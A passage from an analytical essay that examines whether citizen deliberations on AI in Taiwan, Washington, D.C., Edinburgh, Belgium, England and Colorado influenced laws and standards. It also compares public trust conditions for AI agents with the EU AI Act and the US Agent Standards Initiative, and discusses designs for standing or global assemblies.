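In one speech, Tang linked the deliberation to an act on digital signatures passed in May 2024 and an anti-fraud act passed in July. In another, Tang said that participants' ideas "became law" and that deepfake investment scams had fallen by more than 94% in 2025.

The poll cannot have been the source of the first law, because the Cabinet approved the draft amendments on electronic signatures on 29 February, more than three weeks before anyone deliberated (Focus Taiwan, 2024). In a conversation on 27 March, Tang said that the amendment was already in the legislature, apparently with the support of all three parties (archive.tw, 2024). The ministry wanted to give government institutions three years to adopt digital signatures, and the parties wanted one or two. The poll might have helped speed up the law, but the parties were already competing to go faster.

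The anti-fraud act is a better candidate. The Cabinet approved it on 9 May, almost seven weeks after the poll, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* gives 31 July as the date it came into force. The table compares the poll with the act's requirements for platforms, which are taken from a guide by another law firm, Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

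| Proposal in the poll | Support afterwards (change in points) | Closest duty or power in the anti-fraud act |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% (−2.5) | Advertisements must disclose AI-generated likenesses of people |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate integrity standards | 86.9% (−4.9) | Platforms must suspend the accounts of suspected fraudulent advertisers |
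| The government should impose heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI | 85.5% (−4.4) | Fines of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million for breaking anti-fraud duties |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 55.6% (−27.5) | None listed |
| No published question | – | Platforms must verify who places and funds advertisements |
| No published question | – | Platforms that fail to act on a suspected scam may have to compensate victims |

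The first three rows match, though the act covers fraudulent advertising and the poll covered false information in general. The last two rows contain some of the act's strictest rules, and the ministry's published results include no question on either. Participants may still have discussed them. When Tang met technology companies in April, the list of participants' requests included verifying content, for example through digital signatures.

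The government also had good reason to act without a poll, because telecom and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to Winkler Partners. The ministry's report is more careful than Tang's speeches. It describes the results as corresponding to the draft act, and the labelling rule as "in line with public expectations", without claiming that the poll produced either. The case database Participedia lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the poll's impact, but no change in policy.

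Tang also said that more than 85% of participants were happy with the "bundle of policies" and that the rest could live with it. The published results show about 85% support for several separate proposals, but no vote on a bundle. The other 15% includes people who opposed the proposals, and nobody appears to have asked whether they could live with the outcome.

A 94% fall in deepfake scams would be an impressive result for the law, but it would not show where the law came from. Fraud in general continued, and on 30 December 2025 legislators raised the penalties and lowered the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million (Taipei Times, 2025).

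The poll's influence on the anti-fraud act is therefore plausible but unproven. The ministry could make the case much stronger by publishing the draft as it stood on 22 March 2024, the day before the poll. If that draft lacked the rule on AI-generated likenesses and the May version included it, the deliberation would be a likely reason.

### What the companies were asked

The Ministry of Digital Affairs formally followed up on 17 April 2024, when it met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A transcript appears in the ministry's *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang presented three demands from the poll: mark AI-generated material and cite its sources, temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and have the makers of AI tools add watermarks or signatures to show where content came from.

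In reply, Google's representative described a YouTube tool for labelling realistic AI-generated videos, which matched the first demand. Google had already announced the tool in December and launched it in March. Meta's representative agreed that labels were important and said the company was working with others on watermarks. In the recorded answers, neither company committed to anything new.

At the same meeting, Tang described workshops that the ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project had held in 2023, online and in two Taiwanese cities. Tang said that participants helped to write a "constitutional" document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. It is hard to know how much the document changed TAIDE's behaviour without a comparison model like Anthropic's.

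### vTaiwan and the AI Basic Act

vTaiwan, a civic consultation process launched in 2014, works differently from a deliberative poll. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit it with more than 200,000 participants and contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. In December 2024 it held a consultation with the Taiwan Network Information Center on how Taiwan should regulate AI, partly to gather input for a planned AI Basic Act.

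First, 104 people used Polis, an online tool where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorted the participants into five groups by opinion and identified the statements that divided them. Then 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei, where they voted on divisive statements, heard from people in different groups and voted again.

The attendees were self-selected and the organisers collected no demographic data, so the results can't show what Taiwan's public thinks, but legislators could still find useful arguments in them.

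According to Digital Policy Alert, the official consultation on the draft closed on 13 September 2024, more than three months before the workshop. The draft already had seven governance principles, the same number as the final act, so any influence the workshop had is more likely to be in the details than in the broad structure.

The details could still change, because the legislature did not pass the act until 23 December 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* recounts the law's history and mentions consultations with industry, government and academia, expert meetings, and public hearings from April 2025, but not vTaiwan. Someone from the workshop may have raised its ideas at a hearing, but on this evidence the grade is "nothing found".

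The final principles include human autonomy and transparency, which participants in many deliberations have also wanted. Neither principle is specific enough to determine whether an agent may make a payment while its user is asleep.

### Washington, D.C. and Edinburgh

Washington, D.C. has used AI to ask residents for their views on AI. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes the platform, DELiberationIO, which researchers at Stanford and MIT built. Users first consider a topic alone, then answer questions from an AI that prompts them to reflect. They can see how other users' opinions are distributed, and the AI asks follow-up questions to keep the discussion going.

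The researchers first used the platform in the city in March 2025, for discussions about AI in education. On 15 July it was part of a public listening session on how the city government could make better use of AI. The city's technology office reported one main conclusion, that people want AI to make their interactions with government easier.

This conclusion does not distinguish between AI that helps residents and AI that makes decisions about them. A resident may want AI to help her fill in a housing form but not to decide whether she gets the housing. The session's topic also assumed that the government would use AI, and people who dislike AI may have been reluctant to discuss it with an AI. The office reported back what it had heard, but The Stanford Daily mentions no policy or service that changed as a result. The researchers said the platform was still being built, and one of their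 aims was to learn how to design a better one.

Scotland is at an earlier stage. On 10 June 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) announced recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments. An assembly on agents would need to involve whichever government can act on its conclusions. The Scottish government could set rules for agents in Scottish public services, but it could not, for example, make shops refund an agent's mistakes, because the UK Parliament controls most consumer law.

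### What the dates rule out in Belgium, England and Colorado

The Belgian panel called for a "human in the loop", and the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. The panel cannot have caused this match, because EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023 and the panel first met in February 2024. Its messages could only have influenced later decisions, such as guidance on how to apply the act.

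Almost every expert document on AI recommends human oversight, so finding it in a new guideline would be weak evidence that the panel influenced the guideline. Finding one of the panel's less common wishes, such as a guarantee that patients still get time with their doctor, would be better evidence.

In England, the People's Panel on AI was still meeting when governments at the AI Safety Summit issued their joint declaration, so its recommendations came too late for that text. The panel also asked for a global governing body. Politicians and researchers had proposed similar bodies, but the panel's demand that citizens take part was unusual. Seats for randomly selected people on such a body would therefore be a better sign of the panel's influence than the creation of the body itself.

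Colorado passed its consumer AI act in 2024, more than a year before Stanford polled people on its proposals. The poll could therefore influence only how legislators amended the act or how officials applied it. An amendment that matched the poll would not be enough to show influence, because businesses and consumer groups were also trying to change the law. If a legislator quoted the results when proposing an amendment, that would be some evidence of influence, as would a change to a protection that participants had supported and lobbyists had ignored.

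### Trust conditions beside laws and standards

Laws and standards for AI cover some of the same subjects as the conditions for trust that people describe, but they often protect someone else or solve a different problem. The United States announced the Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, presented it on 20 February. The initiative aims for voluntary standards on agents' security, identity and authorisation, meaning what an agent may access or do.

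| What people asked for | EU AI Act | US Agent Standards Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a risky action | Human oversight of high-risk systems, usually by staff of the organisation using them | Standards for what an agent is authorised to do |
| Knowing that the other party is an agent | Providers must make sure people are informed, unless it is obvious | Standards for how agents identify themselves to other systems |
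| Refunds for an agent's mistakes | No general right to a refund | Not among the announced subjects |

The closest match between the public's answers and official action is on disclosure. The EU's disclosure rule seems to protect a waiter who answers a call from a diner's AI agent. A technical identity standard might not, because the agent can prove what it is to the restaurant's booking software without telling the waiter.

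Participants in the industry-wide forum wanted users themselves to be able to approve an agent's actions. The AI Act's rules on human oversight match this less well. They apply to high-risk uses, which include judging whether people qualify for a loan but not buying them shoes. In the loan case, the person overseeing the system works for the bank.

A user can also authorise an agent without approving each thing it does. Suppose the man whose agent orders his blood-pressure tablets has given it permission to use the pharmacy's website. A good authorisation standard would let the pharmacy check that permission and turn away an impostor. It would not show whether the man had noticed that this month's tablets were twice the usual strength, unless it linked the permission to a particular product and dose, as AP2 can link a user's consent to one exact cart.

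The US centre planned to hold listening sessions in April 2026 on education, healthcare and finance. A few months earlier, participants in the forum had been most cautious about two of these areas. Officials would probably have chosen them even without the forum, because all three sectors handle sensitive information under strict rules.

The sessions also had a different purpose, which was to learn what prevents organisations from adopting AI. The centre's acting director gave the example of hospitals and schools that can't reliably evaluate how agents handle personal data. Solving this would help patients too, but a hospital might be ready to adopt an agent as soon as its data is secure, while its patients still want a doctor to approve what the agent does. The centre would learn about that difference only if it also asked patients.

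### A standing or global process

Most of these deliberations happened only once. A government that wanted regular advice on agents could repeat a national poll, keep a permanent panel with changing members, or join other countries in asking the same questions. It could also support a single global assembly, like the one Landemore proposes for decisions on the pace of AI.

Repeated polls are the simplest option. At the April 2024 meeting, Tang said that Taiwan aimed to hold at least two deliberations a year. If each asked a few of the same questions, the government could see whether people's conditions for trusting agents changed as they gained experience with them. However, each new group of participants would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

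A permanent panel would save that time. But its members would gradually become experts, which would strengthen Lafont's objection that participants no longer resemble the public. Replacing a third of them every six months would limit each member to about 18 months, but would require more recruitment and training.

A global assembly would suit agents that deal with people and shops across borders, but it would have few members from small countries. If it had 1,000 members in proportion to population, Taiwan would have about three and Belgium one or two. Organisers could give small countries more seats, but then each Belgian would count for more than each Indian, unless they weighted the votes to correct for this. Linked national panels would allow larger samples and discussions in people's own languages, but they would lose the main advantage of a single assembly, which is that Belgians and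 Indians have to explain their reasons to one another.

Cost affects all of these designs. Taiwan's ministry sent 200,000 text messages and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. Belgium paid its 60 members €320 each, about €19,000 in total, not counting childcare, staff or experts. At the same rate, paying 1,000 members of a global assembly would cost €320,000, and interpreters for dozens of languages could easily cost more. Meeting online would save only the travel costs.

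Timing is a further obstacle. Taiwan's anti-fraud act came into force a little over four months after the poll, which is fast for a law, but developers can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. An assembly that debates the settings of one product may finish after that product has changed. It could give more lasting advice on questions such as whether an agent may ever make a payment its user cannot reverse. Officials could also recruit a panel in advance and call it together when they start drafting a rule.

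The panel also needs a mandate, meaning an agreed task and an authority able to act on its advice. According to Tang, Taiwan's ministry became responsible for large advertising platforms in the same week that it met the companies, so it could take the public's demands straight to the firms it would regulate. AI agents have no single regulator. An approval step for a medicine order may involve payment rules, consumer law, data protection and pharmacy regulation. If an assembly sends one report to all four authorities, each may leave it to the others to act. The organisers could divide the recommendations in advance, so that the payments regulator receives only those about payments.

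Finally, the authority, like a company, should have a duty to answer each recommendation and give its reasons. It need not follow the recommendations, since a few hundred people chosen by lottery have no right to make law for everyone else. Formal standards bodies usually have to answer written comments on a draft, so the organisers of a forum on agents could submit its findings as a comment, with a proposed change to a specific sentence. If the body accepted the change, the drafts would show the sentence before and after.
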